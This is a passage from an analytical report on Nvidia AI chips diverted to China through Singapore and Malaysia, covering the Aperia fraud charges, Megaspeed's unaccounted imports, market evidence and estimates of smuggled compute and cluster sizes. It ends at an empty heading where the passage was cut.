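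The law also made the route easy. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). A company that sends H100s to China through Singapore breaks Singaporean law only if it lies in the process, for example by telling the manufacturer that it will use the servers itself. Malaysia did not require a permit to send such chips onward until July 2025. It still does not require one to import them, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026).

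Singapore's role looks larger than it is because Nvidia reports its sales by the country where the customer receives the bill. In February 2025 a trade minister told Singapore's parliament that products physically delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. The rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no shipment into the country, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). A large bill in Singapore is not evidence of smuggling, because a cloud company's office there can pay for servers that are shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia or the United States.

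Even 1% of Nvidia's revenue would be roughly 40,000 chips at the $31,250 each that the Supermicro case implies. The company sold about $130 billion worth of products in the year to January 2025, and 1% of that is $1.3 billion. The minister said that big companies and the government were the main users of the chips that did arrive. The 1% figure is of little use for understanding the servers in the fraud case, because the defendants bought them from server manufacturers rather than from Nvidia.

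### The fraud case

The case began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Alan Wei was the chief executive of Aperia International, a Singapore technology company, and Aaron Woon was its head of sales. The third man, Li Ming, was a Chinese national who police say controlled another company, Luxuriate Your Life.

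At a press conference a few days later, Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He did not know how many servers there were or whether they had stayed in Malaysia, and said, "We have no visibility beyond our borders."

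Prosecutors first gave the size of the case on 13 March, when they told a court that it involved transactions worth $390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Wei's lawyer asked for proof of the value attributed to his client.

Epoch AI attributes $250 million of this to Aperia and $140 million to Li, and estimates that the money bought about 10,000 H100s for Aperia and 5,600 for Li. Both estimates imply a price of $25,000 per chip. At $31,250 per chip, the $390 million would have bought about 12,500 chips rather than 15,600. The authorities have not published the number of chips or the model, and have said only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips subject to US export controls.

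The next charges came more than a year later, in April 2026, when prosecutors charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim. In July they charged three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life, the first companies prosecuted in the investigation.

The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that between November 2023 and February 2025, the three Aperia executives falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li also allegedly made false statements to Supermicro, telling it twice in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to other companies. A company that leases out servers has a plausible reason to buy thousands of chips, which an ordinary trading company lacks.

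Wei pleaded not guilty in July, and his two colleagues had not yet said how they would plead, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia*. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or any of the three manufacturers of wrongdoing.

The most useful numbers came in November 2026, with the charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Police say the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International and had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Singapore treats this as money laundering. Shi and both companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

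### 917 servers in 41 sales

The 917 servers changed hands in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). If each server held the usual eight chips:

**917 servers ÷ 41 transactions = about 22 servers, or 180 chips, per transaction**

**917 servers × 8 chips = about 7,300 chips in total**

The average sale is close in size to the Florida shipments of about 200 chips, and a little below the 200 to 300 that one vendor in China said companies ordered at a time. There were about four sales a month for ten months, though any one of them would have looked like part of a retail trade. The total was large enough to train GPT-4, if the chips were H100s and ended up together.

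The table shows how much depends on the second condition. It assumes H100s at 40% utilisation and an equal division among sites.

| Number of end sites | Chips at each | Time to match DeepSeek-V3's training compute | Time to match GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,336 | 13 days | 12 weeks |
| 10 | 734 | 4 months | 2 years and 3 months |
| 41 | 179 | 18 months | 9 years |

According to the charges, Aperia sold to only two companies. NJ Global faces 35 counts and Superphi six, so each of the 41 transactions seems to correspond to one count. If the transactions were all of average size, NJ Global bought about 780 servers, or more than 6,000 chips. Repeated sales to the same company look more like deliveries under a standing arrangement than one-off sales to whoever wanted to buy.

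These two buyers also seem to have bought most of Aperia's servers. At $200,000 to $250,000 per server, 917 servers would have cost $183 million to $229 million, or roughly three quarters to nine tenths of the $250 million that Epoch AI attributes to Aperia. The total may have grown since, because the first charges concerned only Dell and Supermicro and later ones added Asus.

However, NJ Global and Superphi may have been resellers. A reseller often buys only after finding a customer, so each of the 41 transactions could have matched an order from a different company in China. The charges don't identify any customers of the two companies. The transactions may also have varied widely in size, since 40 sales of ten servers and one of 517 would produce the same average.

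Aperia may have bought in larger lots than it sold. Its executives face eight fraud charges each over their dealings with the three manufacturers. If each charge concerned one order, and those orders supplied the 917 servers, the average order was for about 115 servers, or 920 chips. By the same reasoning, each of Li's two alleged lies to Supermicro would have concerned about 2,800 chips. A single charge can cover several orders, so these figures are rough guesses, but they suggest that the reported size of a consignment can depend heavily on which sale in the chain investigators documented.

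### After Malaysia

Nobody has publicly shown where the servers went after Malaysia. In March 2025 Shanmugam said there was some basis for assuming that they had gone elsewhere, but declined to speculate and would not comment when reporters asked about DeepSeek. The charges announced since then do not mention a Chinese buyer.

Singapore's investigators have had trouble getting information from abroad. They needed records from the countries where the servers originated and from those where they ended up, and particularly wanted Supermicro's. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said the company had cooperated only to a limited extent. Singapore asked the US authorities for help in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, but by November 2026 it had received little help.

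Malaysian permit records are unlikely to show where the servers went. The last of the 41 sales took place in February 2025, and Malaysia began requiring permits to export, re-export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips in July 2025, under its Strategic Trade Act. Servers that left Malaysia before July would have needed no permit, so nobody would have had to state a destination.

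A trial may not fill this gap either. To convict Aperia's executives, prosecutors have to prove that they lied about the end user, which they could do by showing that Aperia sold the servers to somebody else. The claim that the servers went to China is also weaker in this case than in the American and Taiwanese cases, where prosecutors allege it outright.

### Megaspeed's imports

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the Department of Justice named in its December 2026 indictment, is a much larger buyer than Aperia. It is a spin-off of a Chinese games business and was called 7Road International until 2023. According to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), it imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates between 2023 and November 2025 and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

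According to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, more than 18 times as many as the 917 servers would hold. The dollar figure is consistent with that count, since it works out to about $34,000 per chip. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for.

Megaspeed has maintained that it follows all US and local laws on shipments of advanced technology, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). In November 2026 its chairman said that a US law firm would inventory all its chips and independently verify its compliance.

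The US Commerce and Justice Departments said in November 2026 that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. American officials inspected Megaspeed that same month, with its agreement, but have not published the result. Bloomberg's import figures run five months past the "no sell" decision, so they may include orders placed before the decision and delivered afterward, or purchases from other suppliers. One reported supplier was Aivres, a California server manufacturer.

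Megaspeed's ownership is hard to trace. Its shares passed to Huang Le Limited in March 2023 and then, that November, to the newly formed Swiftdata. C4ADS (2026), an American organisation that traces illicit trade through public records, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. The unclear ownership makes it harder to check whether the buyer, the data-centre tenant and the final customer are really separate companies, though Chinese ownership would not in itself make Megaspeed a smuggler.

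Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025, in the same inquiry that led to the Aperia charges. A year later, they concluded that they had too little evidence to establish that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed an offence over the declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on 24 November 2026 that the investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

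### Chips that stayed and chips that are missing

The 86,000 chips that Nvidia counted were in data centres outside China, where Megaspeed could lawfully install them, so judging by that count they were not smuggled. Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres and brings in its own servers.

These chips must be in large facilities. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 86,000 chips need about 110 megawatts before cooling. If they were spread equally over ten sites, each site would have 8,600, more than enough to repeat GPT-4's training run in 90 days.

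Chinese companies were apparently among those using this capacity. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026), described a network of companies that helped provide advanced computing to Chinese customers, partly through Megaspeed. A Singapore company owned by Alibaba also had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, according to Liang. Renting chips abroad was generally lawful until the American rule of November 2026. Megaspeed's halls are therefore good evidence that Chinese customers wanted large clusters in one place, but not that smugglers had built such clusters in China.

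The 50,000 missing chips could be evidence of that, but only if they went to China. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them were B200s and puts their computing power at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, roughly two fifths of the total in its list of alleged diversions. Its estimate of how many reached China allows that none did.

Such a gap could have several innocent causes. When Nvidia's staff visited, some servers may have been on their way to a site or in a warehouse until a hall with enough power was available. If the visits took place before November 2025, the import figure would include chips that arrived after the count. Megaspeed could also have sold some chips to another company in the region. A gap of more than a third of all imports is large for any one of these explanations, though several together might account for much of it. The law firm's inventory could help explain the gap if Megaspeed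 publishes it along with the locations.

If all the missing Blackwell chips reached China, they could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days in a single hall, more than three times the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. Split equally among a hundred buyers, they would give each about 1,100 H100-equivalents, enough to match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in three months. Even if the chips were widely scattered, some sites could therefore have reached the middle band. Keeping every site below 1,000 H100-equivalents would take well over a hundred roughly equal buyers.

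Some of the missing chips may also appear in the Supermicro case. In April 2026 Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Company-1, the alleged pass-through company, as separate firms with separate suppliers, and added their chips together. The December indictment now alleges that the Supermicro servers went to China on behalf of Megaspeed and other customers, according to Faisal. Adding the chips together is right if Megaspeed had two separate channels, its own imports and Company-1. But if one company passed servers to the other, Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice.

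### The blacklisting

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its entity list. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any item covered by US export rules, and the department will refuse applications by default. The other six include Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba-owned company that had the arrangement with Speedmatrix.

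The listing does not establish what happened to the 50,000 chips. The department cited a significant risk that the seven companies were diverting advanced chips or would do so, but did not state that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) pointed out. A risk is enough for a listing, whereas prosecutors would have to prove that chips moved. The listing also gives no quantities, so it adds almost nothing to what is known about cluster sizes.

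The *Wall Street Journal*'s report connects Megaspeed with the fraud case. Its sources said that Li Ming was deeply involved in Megaspeed, took part in its major decisions and had roles in other companies that traded Nvidia chips. Li has faced charges in Singapore since February 2025 over a different company. If the sources are right, some of the same people were behind both an alleged purchase of a few thousand chips in 2023 and the region's largest importer two years later. That would be consistent with a trade that grew beyond small orders, but the sources are unnamed and no court has tested their claims.

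### Malaysia's checks

By late November 2026, Malaysia had opened inquiries but had not announced charges over Megaspeed's chips. It was already investigating possible breaches of its own laws in March 2025, after the first arrests in Singapore. On 13 November 2026, the trade ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported chips. Six days later, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

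The ministry also denied ever clearing Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. Its officials had visited data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant, but it called the visits routine industry checks. A visit can show that servers are present on a given day, but to find missing ones, officials would have to compare the serial numbers in the racks with import records. The ministry has not said whether they did.

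In principle, Malaysia's permit rule makes the gap easier to investigate for recent imports. If a chip entered the country after July 2025, is no longer there and has no export permit, somebody has probably broken Malaysian law. Earlier departures are harder to prosecute because the permit rule did not yet apply, though customs officers could still bring a case over a false declaration. The lack of charges is therefore weak evidence that the chips stayed, especially those that arrived in 2023 and 2024.

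Malaysia's government has an interest in treating the matter carefully. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that, according to bankers in November, about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled. A finding that tens of thousands of chips had left for China would damage an industry that also serves many lawful customers, while a credible inventory showing that the chips are still in Malaysian data centres would help it.

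### Small sales and large importers

The Singapore and Malaysia investigations weaken one version of the retail view, in which smugglers can obtain only a few machines at a time. Aperia allegedly obtained more than 900 servers from major manufacturers in little over a year, and Megaspeed imported well over a hundred thousand chips. Even if every missing Megaspeed chip is found in Johor, a company with opaque ownership still bought on that scale for more than two years.

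Chips may still reach the border in large numbers and then be scattered once they are in China. The 41 sales could have supplied one hall of 7,300 chips or 41 separate server rooms. The missing 50,000 chips could be in anything from a few very large clusters to none in China at all. Nearly all the public documents trace the chips no further than the Malaysian border, so evidence about how they are divided after that has to come from the Chinese market and the data centres themselves.

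## What market reports, trade records and estimates of the total show

Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so outsiders can observe part of the trade there. Researchers have searched customs records and public tenders, and journalists have interviewed sellers and read their contracts. Most of the sales found in public records were for one server or less, but a few orders reported in the press were for thousands of chips.

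### Small lots in customs records and tenders

C4ADS, the organisation that traced Megaspeed's ownership, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in all:

**$13.4 million ÷ 50 shipments = $268,000 per shipment**

That is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. The investigative group AEOW/INPACT (2025) found even smaller lots in export data. It identified six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. The average shipment was worth about $107,000 and would have held three or four chips.

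Chinese universities and research institutes also buy chips in small numbers. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS found that these institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, often as one item in a much larger order. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely.

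Other searches of tenders found similar amounts. Tenders that Reuters examined in 2024 were worth between $10,000 and $259,000 each, so even the largest would have paid for about one server. In July 2025 the Harbin Institute of Technology bought a single machine with eight A100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. Many of the chips in these tenders are A100s or A800s, which may have entered China lawfully before the controls covered them, so the tenders are better evidence of how much these buyers want than of how much smugglers bring in.

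The number of organisations also suggests some of the chips are widely scattered. Costello (2026), in a study for the data company WireScreen, examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. The network includes army units, defence universities, state-owned enterprises and intermediaries.

These are the buyers the retail view describes. A hospital or a container terminal can do useful work with a few chips, but four A100s are too few to train a large model.

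### Why large sales rarely appear in public records

C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents and warned that its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Sellers who declare restricted chips by name are probably more careless than others, or have too little at stake to bother with a false label.

Customs seizures in Malaysia show how much falsely labelled shipments can vary. In June 2026 officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). At eight chips each, the servers would have held 576 chips. Another seized shipment was worth $12.2 million, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is nearly as much as all 50 shipments in the C4ADS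 records combined. Officials said both seized shipments were bound for another place in Asia.

Tenders have a different bias. State bodies have to publish them, but a private internet company can buy 5,000 chips without announcing it. A search of tenders will therefore find many universities and few of the companies that train large models, regardless of how the chips are divided between them.

The records also cover very little of the trade. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 466,000 smuggled chips had reached China by the end of 2025. At the $31,250 per chip implied by the Supermicro case, they would have cost about $14.6 billion. The shipments and university purchases that C4ADS found add up to $15.1 million, or about a thousandth of that. The records also leave out most of the places where large sales would appear, so they are less informative than a random sample of the same size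 could be.

National trade statistics cover much more. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 100,000 chips at $31,250 each. Some of the gap may be unrelated to smuggling, since countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for classifying or valuing goods. The gap is a useful check on estimates of the total because it doesn't depend on prosecutions or sellers' claims. However, annual totals can't show whether the servers arrived in batches of five or five hundred.

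### What sellers had to offer

In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25, many of whom had dozens of chips a month. In August the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. One of these was the vendor whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Epoch AI concluded from these reports that a substantial quantity of chips was being sold, much of it on a small scale.

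Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Of these, 57 offered servers and 75 offered single cards. Some sellers on one of the sites, the forum Baidu Tieba, also gave their stock, which averaged 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. If those averages held for every listing, the total on offer would have been:

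**57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips**

This matches Grunewald and Fist's figure of around 100,000 H100s for December 2024, but they call the data patchy and likely unreliable. Some listings were probably fake, and two sellers can advertise the same servers if both hope to get them from the same supplier. An average stock of 1,200 is also hard to reconcile with the "dozens" that many sellers described to the *Wall Street Journal*.

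Even accurate stock figures would give only a rough upper limit on what one customer could buy from one seller at once. Grunewald and Fist doubt that large sales take place on such websites, because a big buyer can get lower prices and more reliable delivery by negotiating directly with suppliers further up the chain. Small buyers are more likely to depend on the public market. That market was still active in November 2026, when Chinese companies were openly advertising restricted chips on their websites and in catalogues, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*.

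### Orders for thousands of chips

The same reporting in 2024 also uncovered three orders of about 2,000 chips or more each. In one, an electrical appliance company in eastern China ordered 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The other two were for about 2,000 chips at $103 million and 4,800 chips at about $230 million, and the public accounts don't name the buyers.

If the appliance company put its 2,400 chips in one hall, it could perform about 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The 4,800 chips could supply about 70% of GPT-4's training compute in the same time. Both sites would fall in the middle band.

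An appliance company seems an unlikely developer of large models, so it may have planned to rent out the computing power or resell the servers. But the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia, and a buyer who only wanted to resell the servers could have attracted less attention by placing several smaller orders. The size of the order therefore makes a single large installation somewhat more likely, though the buyer may just have wanted a bulk price.

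Large deals may have been more common than these three cases suggest. In written testimony to the US House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said that reporters for the technology publication The Information had interviewed people from eight H100 smuggling networks in mid-2024. According to Allen, each network provided evidence of completed transactions worth more than $100 million. At around $50,000 per chip, as in the orders above, that amount would buy at least 2,000 H100s. Allen's wording does not make clear whether each network's total came from a single deal or many small ones.

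Lot sizes also seem to have grown. Grunewald and Fist note that reports from 2023 described sales of tens of chips, mostly A100s, while later reports described brokers selling hundreds or thousands at a time. This could partly reflect better reporting, but Allen's industry sources also dated the first large H100 operations to early 2024.

### A billion dollars in three months

The *Financial Times* published the strongest market evidence for 2025. Its reporters used sales contracts, company documents and interviews to estimate that more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had been sold in China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20 (summarised in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*). The most popular chip was the B200.

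Sellers offered the B200 in ready-built "racks" about the size of a large suitcase and weighing 150 kilograms, for around $550,000 each, according to the Indian magazine Swarajya. That description fits a single eight-chip server, not a full cabinet. At that price, $1 billion would buy:

**$1 billion ÷ $550,000 = about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 chips**

If all the chips were B200s, they would have the computing power of about 36,000 H100s. Epoch AI assumes a cheaper mix, with B200s making up 55%, which gives 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. On either estimate, a single buyer with all the chips would have had enough computing power for a 90-day training run more than five times the size of GPT-4's.

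The customers in the contracts seem somewhat larger than those in the tenders. Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025) reports that the distributors were selling to suppliers of data centres that serve Chinese AI groups. Such a supplier has reason to buy dozens or hundreds of servers for one project, but it may also have many projects, each for a different client.

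Gate of the Era, a company founded only that February in Anhui province, accounted for much of the trade. It sold close to $400 million worth of B200 servers, according to Swarajya. By the same arithmetic, this is about 5,800 chips, or 14,500 H100-equivalents. A single customer buying all of them would have had a site in the top band, above 10,000 H100-equivalents, while 25 customers buying equal shares would have had about 580 each.

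The sale of chips in eight-chip servers is consistent with both large and small clusters. Lawful data centres are also built from such servers, and a buyer could be a university that wants one or an owner who joins 500 with network switches and cables. Nvidia told the *Financial Times*, and later The Wire China, that data centres made from smuggled products are uneconomic.

### How Epoch AI estimates the total

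Most smuggling goes undetected, so estimates of the total have to extrapolate from known cases. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to show how widely the totals vary.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then be sold to a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips at each point separately and combined the estimates.

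**The diversion model** starts from chips that leave lawful channels. Epoch AI listed the alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It allowed for between half and all of the alleged $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case, and between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips in the Megaspeed case. It also applied a general discount for reporting errors, assuming a median accuracy of 80%.

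The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that investigators or journalists have noticed. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It set the rate above those for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments.

A rough version of the calculation needs only the middle values. Taking three quarters of Supermicro's 141,000 H100-equivalents, half of Megaspeed's 111,000 and all of the other 30,000 leaves about 191,000. Then:

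**191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = about 610,000 H100-equivalents**

The full simulation gave a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. If investigators had noticed 10% of the trade, the same calculation would give 1.5 million, and if they had noticed 80%, it would give 190,000. Epoch AI's main text gives 10% to 80% as the plausible range, though one of its notes gives 10% to 60%.

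The detection rate also matters for estimating the size of end sites. If it is 25%, nobody has described the schemes behind three quarters of the chips, and those schemes could be smaller or larger on average than the known ones. Epoch AI's model estimates only the total, so it does not require this information.

**The resale model** starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it put the number of sellers between 38 and 150, following Grunewald and Fist, and the yearly sales of each between 204 and 12,000 chips. The middle of each range, on the multiplying scale that suits such wide ranges, is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips:

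**75 × 1,600 = about 120,000 chips a year through sellers**

Some end users arrange their own imports without a reseller, so Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of chips pass through the market, which raises the figure to roughly 146,000. For the months of the H20 ban in 2025, it allowed for much larger sellers, of up to about 40,000 chips a year, because of Gate of the Era. The resale model gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

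Epoch AI combined the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model because indictments contain specific quantities. Its final median estimate is **660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million**. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power at the time.

Neither model includes the number of buyers. If a seller moves 1,600 chips a year, the total is the same whether six customers take about 270 each or one customer takes them all.

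### Other estimates

Two other estimates used similar methods. Grunewald and Fist covered only 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, added its own simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 17,000 to 770,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | about 194,000 to 1.3 million |
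| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Most of the difference between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates comes from the type of chip. Epoch AI counts only about a quarter more chips than ChinaTalk, but it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were the more powerful Blackwells.

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI used parts of their model in its resale calculation. All three also relied on many of the same news reports. If those reports are badly wrong about the number of sellers or their sales, all three estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

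A single case can also change the estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment. ChinaTalk also questioned how useful the smuggled chips would be in large clusters, since Nvidia would not service them, but said it was unclear how easily other engineers could repair them.

Grunewald and Fist come closest to modelling the competing retail and wholesale views, although their scenarios describe exporters, not the sites where the chips end up. In one scenario, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, and dozens of vendors in China sell them. In the other, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and send a large share of them to China. Grunewald and Fist gave a 95% chance that smugglers were using shell companies and small vendors in 2024,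 and about a 20% chance that large cloud companies were also involved.

The larger allegations since then, over Megaspeed and Supermicro's pass-through customer, look more like the cloud-company scenario. Megaspeed and the customer were both already buying in 2024. If the allegations hold up, Grunewald and Fist gave too little weight to wholesale exporters because nearly all the reporting available to them was about small sellers. The evidence on end sites could be skewed in the same way.

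Epoch AI does not appear to have revised its April estimate of the total. In late November 2026, *Geopolitics of AI*, its running list of its work on the subject, had no newer estimate of smuggling. In October, Epoch AI published a separate dataset, based largely on customs records, which put about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 in China, including chips made there. The April estimate implies a similar share, about 9%, but it stops at the end of 2025, so it leaves out the shipments that officials in Taiwan and Malaysia reported in 2026.

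### Two exporters and most of the known chips

Epoch AI's list of diversion cases is very uneven. Supermicro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed for about 111,000:

**(141,000 + 111,000) ÷ 282,000 = 89%**

The other ten entries make up the remaining 11%. The two large cases account for a slightly smaller share of the number of chips, 83%, because Epoch AI assumes that many of their chips were Blackwells.

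The total would remain concentrated even if some of the allegations were false. If none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, Supermicro would account for more than 80% of the rest. If, in addition, the only Supermicro servers that reached China were the $510 million worth that prosecutors say went there in spring 2025, Supermicro would still account for about half. In a separate tally, the data company Datenna (2026) put six cases of attempted evasion between August 2025 and March 2026 at $2.8 billion, of which the alleged Supermicro purchases would account for $2.5 billion.

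Most of the known chips left lawful channels through a very small number of companies. This is strong evidence that smuggling does not consist mainly of travellers and small traders carrying a few chips each. The list of known cases leaves out any undetected smuggling, but by Epoch AI's central figures, small schemes would have to be far harder to detect than large ones to account for most smuggled chips.

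The 89% figure shows much less about who ended up with the chips, because the brokers who allegedly handled most of the Supermicro servers may each have had several customers. The alleged ties to a few large customers make it less likely that the chips were widely scattered in this case, but that evidence is separate from the 89% figure.

### One total, two distributions

Two invented distributions show how little the total determines. Both add up to Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents.

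| H100-equivalents at each site | Sites if the chips are scattered | Sites if the chips are concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 600 |
| 400 | 800 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 70 | 0 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 50 |
| 25,000 | 0 | 16 |
| **Total H100-equivalents** | **660,000** | **660,000** |

In the scattered case, 79% of the computing power is at sites with fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents, and no site reaches the top band. Pooling could make a large difference in this case. One of the 400-chip sites would take about eight months to match DeepSeek-V3's training compute, but ten of them would take less than a month if they could work together without loss.

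In the concentrated case, 61% of the computing power is in 16 large halls. The owner of any one hall could match GPT-4's training compute in under a month with ordinary methods and would gain little by linking it to small sites.

Most of the evidence in this section would look the same in both cases. Two exporters could have supplied either set of sites. Even in the concentrated case, 600 of the 666 sites are small, so researchers would find many universities with a server or two under either distribution.

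The three orders for thousands of chips help a little to distinguish between the two distributions. They make it likely that some sites were in the middle band by 2024, but both distributions include such sites. No market report describes a single buyer taking more than 10,000 chips, which a site in the top band would have needed when H100s were the best chips on sale.

Stronger chips have since made it harder for smuggled compute to stay spread across very small clusters. A customer who ordered 200 H100s twice in 2024 would have had 400 H100-equivalents. The same number of B200s would have brought the customer's site to the edge of the middle band.

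## What is known about the sites where the chips run

The most direct evidence about where the chips run comes from filings by Chinese lenders. When a company in China borrows against its servers, the lender describes the machines in a central-bank registry, often with an address. In November 2026 reporters began publishing findings from these filings, most of them about a single data centre in Shanghai.

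These filings have weaknesses too. The description usually comes from the borrower, who benefits from a high valuation. The same servers can appear in more than one financing deal, and the filings don't show how the equipment entered China. Companies that pay cash don't appear in them.

### The Shanghai data centre

The Yangtze River Delta centre is a $6.3 billion complex developed by the gaming company Century Huatong, according to Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026). Century Litong, one of the companies with servers there, rents out computing power and is an Nvidia "preferred cloud partner". The site is also linked to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under US investigation. According to China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026), Century Huatong holds an interest in 7Road Holdings, whose former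 overseas subsidiary became Megaspeed.

Between May and December 2024, Century Litong entered five leasing agreements covering up to 512 servers, with a declared value of about $200 million. Four of the five placed the equipment at the Shanghai centre. With eight chips in each server:

**512 servers × 8 chips = 4,096 chips**

If the five leases were equal in size, the four at the Shanghai site would cover about 3,300 chips. Some of the leases may overlap, so the safest figure is 1,024 chips, from a single deal for 128 servers at the centre. That many chips would put a site at the bottom of the middle size band and could match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in a little over three months.

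### Which chips they were

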